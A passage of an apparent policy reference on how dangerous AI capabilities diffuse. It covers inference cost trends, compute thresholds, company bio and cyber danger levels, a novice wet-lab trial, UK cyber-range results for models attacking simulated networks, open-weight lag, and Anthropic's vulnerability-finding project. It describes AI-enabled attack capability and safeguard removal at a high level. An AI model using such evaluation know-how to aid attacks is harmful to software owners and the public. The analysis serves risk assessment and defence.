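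Zhu's index falls slowly partly because it covers cheap and expensive models at every level of quality, whereas the faster measures follow buyers who always pick the best bargain. The rate of decline also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the highest scores on the science test GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while that of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The faster measures are more appropriate for a small actor who wants one particular capability and will use any model that has it. A fall of 5- to 13-fold a year seems reasonable for planning.

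Even that range is uncertain, because Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen after adjusting for quality. This doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate, since Zhu's task data covered only 14 of the 87 models behind it and relied on token counts from a single date. But Zhu's main index also stopped falling between January and July 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even though reaching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending, so a user with a constant budget would have seen scores improve only about half as fast.

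Ord expects this to end the period in which nearly everyone had access to the same AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else. OpenAI already charges ten times as much for the service that uses the most inference compute.

Ord also thinks that the first AI systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, but evidence so far suggests otherwise. In an analysis for Redwood Research, the longest tasks that models complete half the time cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, and this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. This suggests that bills are rising because models do more work. A company replacing paid labour can easily afford such costs, but a student or a lone attacker still has to raise the money.

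### Rules based on training compute

A threshold for training compute doesn't count the compute that users devote to inference after training. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much compute for inference can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much for pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, might therefore perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if somebody used 10,000 times as much compute for inference.

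Few people could afford to do this for every task, but someone with a handful of important tasks could, and Ord considers factors as high as 100,000 possible in such cases. However, methods of using more inference often stop improving results beyond a certain level of spending. The HealthBench result is an example, and it shows why no single exchange rate between training and inference holds for every subject.

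*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, which Ord cites, is one of the main defences of compute thresholds. It treats training compute as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, where their risk is judged. Inference scaling makes training compute less useful as a measure of danger, but it affects its use as a filter less. The filter will miss some smaller models that become dangerous with enough inference, but it still catches the largest ones, which also benefit from extra inference.

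Ord likewise doesn't conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. He suggests a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to reason at length, or tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. The first would make the rules more complicated. The second is closer to what regulators want to know, though AISI's results show how much the outcome of such tests depends on the size of the budget.

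Training can also do some things that inference can't. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, agrees that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But further reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

Ord also expects monitoring of large data centres and export controls on chips to become less effective at limiting who can use advanced AI, because developers usually need many chips in one place for training but can spread inference over many smaller sites. Stolen weights would be worth less to a commercial rival, who would still have to pay to run the model at scale, but just as much to a thief who needed only a few answers.

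Besides running models for users, developers can use inference during training, by letting a model work at length on problems and then training a new model on the results. DeepMind improved AlphaGo Zero this way over many rounds. That compute counts towards a training threshold, but Ord points out that the EU's rules require oversight only when a company puts the model on the market. Until then, a company could have a far more capable model than anyone outside knew.

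### One success or many copies

Some harms require only one good answer from a model. In AISI's cyber tests, attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, an attacker would spend about $200 per success, which almost anyone can afford. A tenfold fall in price, to $20, would hardly change who could carry out such an attack. Whether the model could succeed at all would matter much more.

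Other harms depend on volume. Suppose a criminal group wants to deceive a million people, each with a separate conversation that costs $1. The campaign costs $1 million. If the price falls tenfold, it costs $100,000, which many more groups can afford. The largest operators still gain from having more compute than everyone else, because they can reach more people. Mass surveillance and automating research also require running many copies of a model.

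How much a larger inference budget helps also depends on how easily results can be checked. An attacker can try a hundred AI-written exploits on a private copy of the target's software and keep the one that works. A larger budget helps less with making a pathogen, because finding out which of a hundred AI-written protocols is correct requires laboratory work.

Testing a model with a very large budget can give early warning of what small actors will be able to do later. McFadyen and colleagues note that results at high budgets indicate what well-funded actors could achieve, and results at low budgets indicate what people with few resources could achieve. If costs fall tenfold a year, a run that costs $10,000 today will cost $100 in two years. A government that tested models only with cheap runs would learn of a capability that takes a $10,000 run today at about the time everyone else could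 afford it.

Defenders often need to run many copies of a model, because an attacker has to find only one flaw in a system while its owner has to find and repair as many as possible. A large software company can search its own code with a hundred times an attacker's budget before releasing it, but a hospital that runs old software probably can't search on that scale.

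## Biological and cyber capability as danger thresholds

AI companies' safety policies set danger levels for biology and cyberattacks, as if each danger began at a fixed level of capability. If it did, cheaper training would let more people reach each level on a roughly predictable schedule. Tests from 2025 and 2026 can be used to check how well this matches reality.

### What the biological levels claim

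OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biological and chemical capability. A model is at the "High" level if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background in a relevant subject) create a known threat. The help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Because that baseline is fixed, a model stays at the level even when equally good models become common. A model is at the "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

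Anthropic draws a similar line between chemical and biological weapons that somebody has already developed (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, a CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain existing weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results.

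The companies have usually applied these levels without being certain that a model had reached them. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) records that in May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold then in its policy, and released the model with stronger safeguards. A year later, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed CB-1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic now treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as having CB-1 abilities. Anthropic judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but added protections against both kinds of weapon, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*.

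As a precaution, OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases this on four sets of questions about laboratory work. The expert mark in the table is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, except for tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down), where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

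| Test | Questions | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four marks, but one of these results depends on how OpenAI scores refusals. In the tacit-knowledge test, the model refused or only partly answered 16 of the 60 questions, and it would have had to get 10 of them right to reach the expert mark. OpenAI counts all 16 as correct to get an upper limit on the model's knowledge. This is reasonable for a safety test, but it means that Astra might not be above the mark. OpenAI also thinks that two of the four tests may have become too easy to distinguish recent models.

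OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction for the Critical level, and Astra fell short on all of them. On a test of predicting how small changes affect the function of a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.30 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On another test, it did no better than its predecessor. OpenAI set the cut-off for the protein test at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says such cut-offs are difficult to set. Nobody has shown that a model becomes much more dangerous on passing 0.60, so Astra's distance from the Critical level partly reflects a judgement about where to set the cut-off.

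AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that models do very well on written questions. It reports that a model first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that later models exceed the experts by up to 60%. A model that answers such questions well may still be unable to help a beginner do laboratory work, and a large experiment has tested whether models can.

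### A trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

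The main outcome was completion of all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial would probably have missed a moderate effect, so this result does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

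A statistical model that combines all five tasks, but was not planned in advance, suggests that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made people less successful. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helped, and it makes more than a 2.6-fold improvement on a typical task unlikely.

AI helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the participants using it succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 cases. AI therefore mostly helped participants start the tasks and get further through them. Some of these participants might have finished with more time, which a count of successes after eight weeks would not show.

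The trial also suggests some reasons why excellent test scores led to so little success. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell culture looks like or how to keep equipment sterile.

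The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stronger safeguards a few weeks earlier because it could not rule out a serious biological risk. The trial doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right. A 1.4-fold improvement might or might not count as "significantly" helping a novice, because no policy defines the word numerically.

### What a 2025 trial cannot show about later models

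GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model the participants had, and they had it for only about the last two weeks. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra came later and might help much more. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk from frontier models. They mention newer biology tools that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, and expect people to get better at using AI for help.

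Better models seem likely to help with some of the trial's obstacles more than others. Wrong sequences and wrong materials are errors of knowledge, and a more accurate model would make fewer of them. A correct written answer may not help someone who contaminates a cell culture through poor technique. A repeat of the trial with 2026 models might therefore find a larger effect on the DNA task than on tasks that depend on manual skill. Until someone runs one, the 1.4-fold estimate is best treated as applying only to the generation of models tested. OpenAI also says that further laboratory studies may change its decision to treat Astra as High.

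The trial was also easier than a real attempt would be. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a list, so they did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain anything from a supplier. They did the tasks separately instead of combining them into a complete project.

### Skill and materials

The chance of completing a project with several necessary stages is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones:

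P(success) = P(sound plan) × P(materials) × P(laboratory work)

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 50% chance of forming a sound plan, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials and a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work. The overall chance of success is 0.25%. An adviser that gave perfect help with planning would raise the first figure to 100%, which would double the overall chance to 0.5%. If the adviser also made the laboratory work 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would be 0.7%. Any further increase would have to come from the materials or the laboratory work, because planning is already at 100%.

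This is why a model can pass an expert mark on a written test long before the danger changes much. It is also why controls on materials, such as the DNA order screening that Toner recommends, remain useful when the knowledge has spread. In the example, halving the chance of obtaining materials cancels the whole benefit of a perfect plan.

These barriers can weaken too. Hong and colleagues mention AI systems with tools that automate laboratory work, and OpenAI's definition of Critical includes a model that runs the equipment itself. A novice who could leave the practical work to a machine would no longer need laboratory skills, though somebody would still have to supply the machine and the materials. The biological threshold therefore depends on progress in laboratory automation and on who can use it, as well as on the compute behind the model.

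### Biology models that need little compute

In the simple model of diffusion, a dangerous capability takes a great deal of compute at first and gets cheaper later. Specialised biology models do not fit this pattern well. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the first AlphaFold took roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, which is a hundred-thousandth of the European Union's threshold for general models and costs $200 at the price used in the earlier example. Almost anyone can afford that immediately, so small actors don't have to wait for the price to fall, and the largest spender gets no period of exclusive access.

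Data and expertise are the more serious obstacles in such cases. A small team needs good measurements to train on, researchers who understand both biology and machine learning, and someone who can interpret the output. Predicting protein structures is also only a small part of what an attacker would have to do. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, with specialised biology models as an exception.

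General models have not replaced specialised ones. In an OpenAI test of DNA sequence design, GPT-6 Astra beat Ledidi, a free program made for that purpose, on only 11% of tasks. OpenAI has since retired the test, mainly because the scores depended on other models' predictions, which may not match what happens in a real cell. But the result is still a reason not to judge biological capability by a model's size.

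Large models can still matter by making specialised ones easier to build. The nonprofit SecureBio tested how well AI agents could independently reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that ability keeps improving, someone with little training in machine learning could use a frontier model to build a small biology model, whose training run would use far too little compute to be covered by any rule based on compute.

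### Cyber levels and the UK's attack simulations

OpenAI's cyber levels refer to the targets a model can attack. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets (systems with a fair amount of protection). It reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

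The UK AI Security Institute measures something close to the second condition with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. In the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and later in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, becoming the second model to finish one of the institute's full simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports this as a sign that the progress is not limited to one company's models.

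With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. The first completions are still a real change, since earlier models had all stopped partway. An attacker who could try five times would have an 83% chance of at least one success if the success rate were 30%, and a 99% chance if it were 60%.

That calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which is true on the range but seldom on a company's network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-defended network, the first clumsy attempt might alert somebody who then blocks the other four. Success on the range is good evidence that a model can plan and carry out a long attack, but weaker evidence of how it would fare against active defenders.

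### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cyber. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and that only a small group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber abilities.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI does not rely on that score, because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these too, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

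The most direct evidence comes from long runs in which Astra attacked real software. It could use up to 64 helper agents, and OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a hardened operating system, it turned a newly found flaw into a working attack within 12 hours.

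An outside assessment by the security firm Irregular was more mixed. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

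OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". The word covers a wide range of protection, and OpenAI's condition also requires success against "many" such systems, with no number specified. The evidence supports a large increase in ability, but whether it puts Astra just above or just below the Critical level depends on how one reads "hardened" and "many".

### How soon open-weight models follow

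In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The institute compared the models on 70 short tasks and on its ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. Both lagged further behind on the ranges. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier when it was released. A lag of four to seven months therefore understates how far DeepSeek's model trails on long attacks.

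GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI does not know whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. People who modify the model might overcome either problem. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Cost fell along with the lag. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference between models released five months apart. AISI calculated these figures from advertised prices, so actual costs may differ. The saving matters most to an attacker with thousands of targets.

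The estimate is a poor guide to when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had seen, and the open-weight models in its comparison matched only closed models from before those jumps. A later joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart suggests that the jumps were hard to match. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, and it failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months also puts the lag at the upper end of the July range. The narrowing that the institute saw in early 2026 may therefore not have lasted.

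Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Even effective safeguards would offer little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can often remove them. Once such a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, its developer cannot withdraw it.

### A threshold that moves

The ability needed for a successful cyberattack rises over time because defenders repair the flaws that attackers use. OpenAI and Irregular have reported the flaws that Astra found, or are doing so, and updates will stop the corresponding attacks on systems that install them. An attacker with a model as capable as Astra would then have to find new flaws, and would need a better model or more compute if defenders had already removed the easy ones.

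The earlier formula for a small actor's wait can include this movement. The extension is this reference's own. Suppose again that a capability costs M times the actor's budget today and that efficiency improves by a factor g each year. If better defences multiply the effective compute needed for a successful attack by h each year, the wait in years becomes

T = ln M / (ln g − ln h)

When h = 1, nothing moves and the formula is the same as before. The table uses M = 1,000, g = 10, and invented values of h.

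| Yearly growth in what an attack requires (h) | Wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years |
| 2 | 4.3 years |
| 3 | 5.7 years |
| 5 | 10 years |
| 10 or more | the actor never catches up |

In the last row, defences improve as fast as the attacker does. If that improvement comes from the best available models, the attacker's chances depend on the relative lead of the defenders' models over its own. Pilz and colleagues similarly suggest that leading developers could find and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker models.

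For a system that nobody updates, h stays at 1. An old hospital machine will be no harder to attack next year than it is now, while models that can attack it keep getting cheaper. Patches can make matters worse for owners who don't install them, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is. ExploitBench gives models this information about each flaw, along with the old version of the software. Cyber capability therefore has no single danger level. A model may already be past the level for neglected systems but still far from the level for the best-defended ones, which keeps rising.

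This difference affects what test results mean after a few years. The British institute's range stays the same unless someone rebuilds it, so a model's score measures a fixed level of ability. OpenAI's Critical level refers to hardened real-world systems, so a model that met the definition in September 2026 might not meet it in 2028 if defenses improve.

In biology, the closest equivalent to a software patch is a countermeasure such as a vaccine or better outbreak detection. A company can update millions of machines in a day, but developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes far longer. The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous therefore changes slowly, mostly because of developments outside AI, such as stricter controls on materials or cheaper laboratory automation. A better model helps defenders less in biology than in cyber. According to Pilz and colleagues,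 biotechnology may strongly favour the attacker.

They do not claim that this can be known in advance for every capability. They cite a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defence changes in several military settings as both sides invest more. The review found large differences between technologies. A capability that favours attackers when few people have it may favour defenders once everyone does, or the other way round. It is therefore risky to assume that biology will always resemble a fixed threshold and that cyber will always resemble a race.

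### Where risk rises gradually

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that most of the harm from some dangers may come when a model crosses a threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not support this idea well, because they found no point at which novices suddenly became able to do the work. Some people succeeded without AI, and somewhat more people probably progressed further with it.

Small changes of this kind can matter in a large population. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt something harmful and 1% of them succeed without AI. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes rises from 10 to 14; at 2.6 times, it rises to 26. Neither figure shows where to put a threshold, and the harm may depend more on how many people try than on how much AI helps each of them. A model that helps each person only slightly but persuades ten times as many to try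 would do more damage than a more helpful model that hardly anyone uses.

A gradual rise also makes it harder to date the spread of a capability. Suppose a model's success rate at some task climbs from 10% to 90% as effective compute increases a hundredfold. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, an actor with a constant budget will take two years to go from 10% to 90%. An official who waits for reliable success will act two years later than one who responds to occasional success.

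Companies have changed their policies partly for this reason. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy around regular reports that quantify the combined risk from all its released models. In May it also revised the CB-2 level. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from the start of a project to its end. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but a model that speeds up an expert team without replacing anyone might have met only the old wording. A company can therefore move a "fixed" level by rewriting it, even when neither the models nor the world has changed.

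The tests for a level can also become outdated as models improve. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1, the newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was some months old, dating from May 2026. A company without a good test for a dangerous ability may find no evidence that a model has crossed the threshold and conclude that it hasn't. gentic.news argues that this biases such decisions towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would shift the bias towards caution. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* took a similar approach, grading each risk on four levels from low to critical so that the company could respond before a threat became severe. The 2025 version keeps only the top two levels.

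More levels would give earlier warning, but each needs a definition and a test, and Astra's results show how hard it is to apply even two. For biology, a company could instead report how much a model raises novices' success rate in the laboratory, and how uncertain that estimate is, as Hong and colleagues did. This would take months and require a much larger trial than theirs, because 153 people were too few to distinguish a useful assistant from a useless one. Written tests are faster, so companies will probably keep using them for models they want to release within weeks.

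## Using a lead as time to prepare

A company that reaches a dangerous capability first can use its lead to prepare as well as to sell a better product. If it recognises the danger, it and others can use the months before rivals catch up to reduce the harm the capability could do. Whether this works depends on how long the lead lasts and how long the preparations take. In 2026, Anthropic tried this approach on a large scale in cybersecurity.

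### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer opens when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have a particular dangerous capability. If nobody foresees it, the buffer opens only when someone builds a model that has it. It closes when the capability is widely available. Its length is therefore the sum of two periods:

buffer = (time from forecast to first model) + (time from first model to wide availability)

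Suppose that tests in January show a capability is near, a company builds a model with it in July, and anyone can download an equivalent model the following July. The buffer is 18 months, and the company's lead makes up 12 of them. Faster efficiency gains (a higher g) shorten that lead, and therefore the buffer, because the lag is ln R / ln g.

Toner proposes lengthening the buffer with better forecasts, which would start it earlier, and limited delays, which would end it later. On forecasting, she welcomes the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025, she judged that the buffer had already started for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving such help. On delays, she values the existing practice of keeping the best new models private, with openly available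 equivalents following months or years later.

A month gained from a forecast can be less useful than a month gained from delay. Before the model exists, a government can pay for vaccine factories and a hospital can improve its backups. But defenders need the model itself to use it to look for flaws in software. A forecast may also be wrong, or people may ignore it until somebody demonstrates the danger.

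### Defences with and without AI

Some preparations use the leader's better model, while others could be done without any AI. Most of the examples in the table come from Toner, who offers them as a sketch, not as expert recommendations.

| Danger | Defences that use better AI | Defences that need no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Searching code for flaws, writing repairs, detecting intrusions | Installing updates, multi-factor authentication, training for operators of critical infrastructure, recovery plans |
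| Biological attacks | Disease monitoring with AI, judging the risk of new compounds | Screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, building capacity to make vaccines |

The measures in the last column are useful even if forecasts about AI are wrong. Stockpiled masks also help in a natural epidemic, and a company that screens DNA orders can stop a dangerous one whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook. But some of the measures take a long time. A government might fill a warehouse with masks within a year, while a universal flu vaccine, which Toner also mentions, could easily take longer than any buffer that a lead in AI provides.

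Patching, the repair of flaws in software, needs both AI and people. A model may find a flaw and write the repair in an afternoon. Somebody must then check and publish the repair, and everyone who uses the software must install it. A better model speeds up finding flaws and writing repairs much more than it speeds up installing them.

### The balance between attack and defence

The offence–defence balance describes whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a simple model of cyberattacks to suggest that growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

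A small calculation, which is this reference's own, shows how that can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender finds and repairs each one in time with probability d. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

P = 1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]¹⁰

| Attacker finds (a) | Defender repairs in time (d) | Chance of a usable flaw |
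|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% | 99.9% |

When both sides have poor tools, the attacker often finds nothing. Moderately good tools help the attacker more than the defender, because the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. With excellent tools on both sides, few flaws remain and the defender is safer than at the start. But in the last row the defender repairs only half of the flaws in time, so it is almost certain to leave at least one open, even if it found all ten with the best model in the world.

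Real attackers and defenders do not search for flaws independently. In May 2026, Linux founder Linus Torvalds said that Linux's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. This overlap also helps defence, because if similar models tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first can remove many of those that an attacker would later find.

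In biology, a head start with a stronger model helps less. Even if the model designed a good vaccine for an engineered virus within a day, people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the virus spread.

### What Project Glasswing gave defenders

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It had found that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and it expected other developers to have similar models before long. It therefore gave the model to selected defenders first and kept it from the general public.

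Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered the group up to $100 million in credits for using it, and gave $4 million to organisations that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

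Some of the first flaws Mythos Preview found were very old. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Maintainers had repaired all of these before the announcement.

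In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its claims. The Firefox comparison is some evidence against his first point, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. His second point was largely right in June, when most of the details were still secret.

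Some of that secrecy is justified, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired would help attackers. Anthropic therefore keeps a public ledger with a hash of each finding, which is a code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can compute the hash again, and a match shows that nobody has altered the text since the hash was posted. Until then, the ledger does not let outsiders judge how important the flaw is.

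In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, even the enlarged project reached less than 1% of them, although each partner's repairs also protect everyone who uses its software.

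### Finding faster than fixing

For a single flaw, the project gave defenders enough time. Anthropic reported in May that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By the industry's usual practice, its details become public around 45 days after the patch, so that users can install the update first. The whole process then takes about two months. (Anthropic's average can cover only flaws that somebody had already patched, so the typical flaw may take longer.)

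On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would be 8 to 14 months after the project began. If that forecast was right and nobody released such a model without safeguards earlier, the buffer for cyber capabilities was several times as long as one repair takes.

The difficulty was the number of flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open-source part of the work, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records what it showed in May. Candidates are all the possible flaws the models flagged, before anyone checked them.

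| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patched flaws by about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if no more reports arrived. This estimate is crude, since some reports are mistaken or concern flaws that hardly matter, and maintainers may get faster. But at the current pace, the backlog would have to shrink to less than a third of its size for maintainers to clear it within a buffer of 8 to 14 months.

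The number of reports would be even higher if Anthropic had not removed duplicates. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell between October and November because many of the reported findings were duplicates.

People are the bottleneck at each stage. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed that 94% of the ones they checked were real. Anthropic had not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity, and in May some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly so that they could keep up. Security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70.

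Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic code-scanning product, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is because the companies fix their own programs, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and on coordination between several parties. In this case, a weaker model used by organisations with paid staff led to more repairs than a stronger one whose findings went to overworked volunteers.

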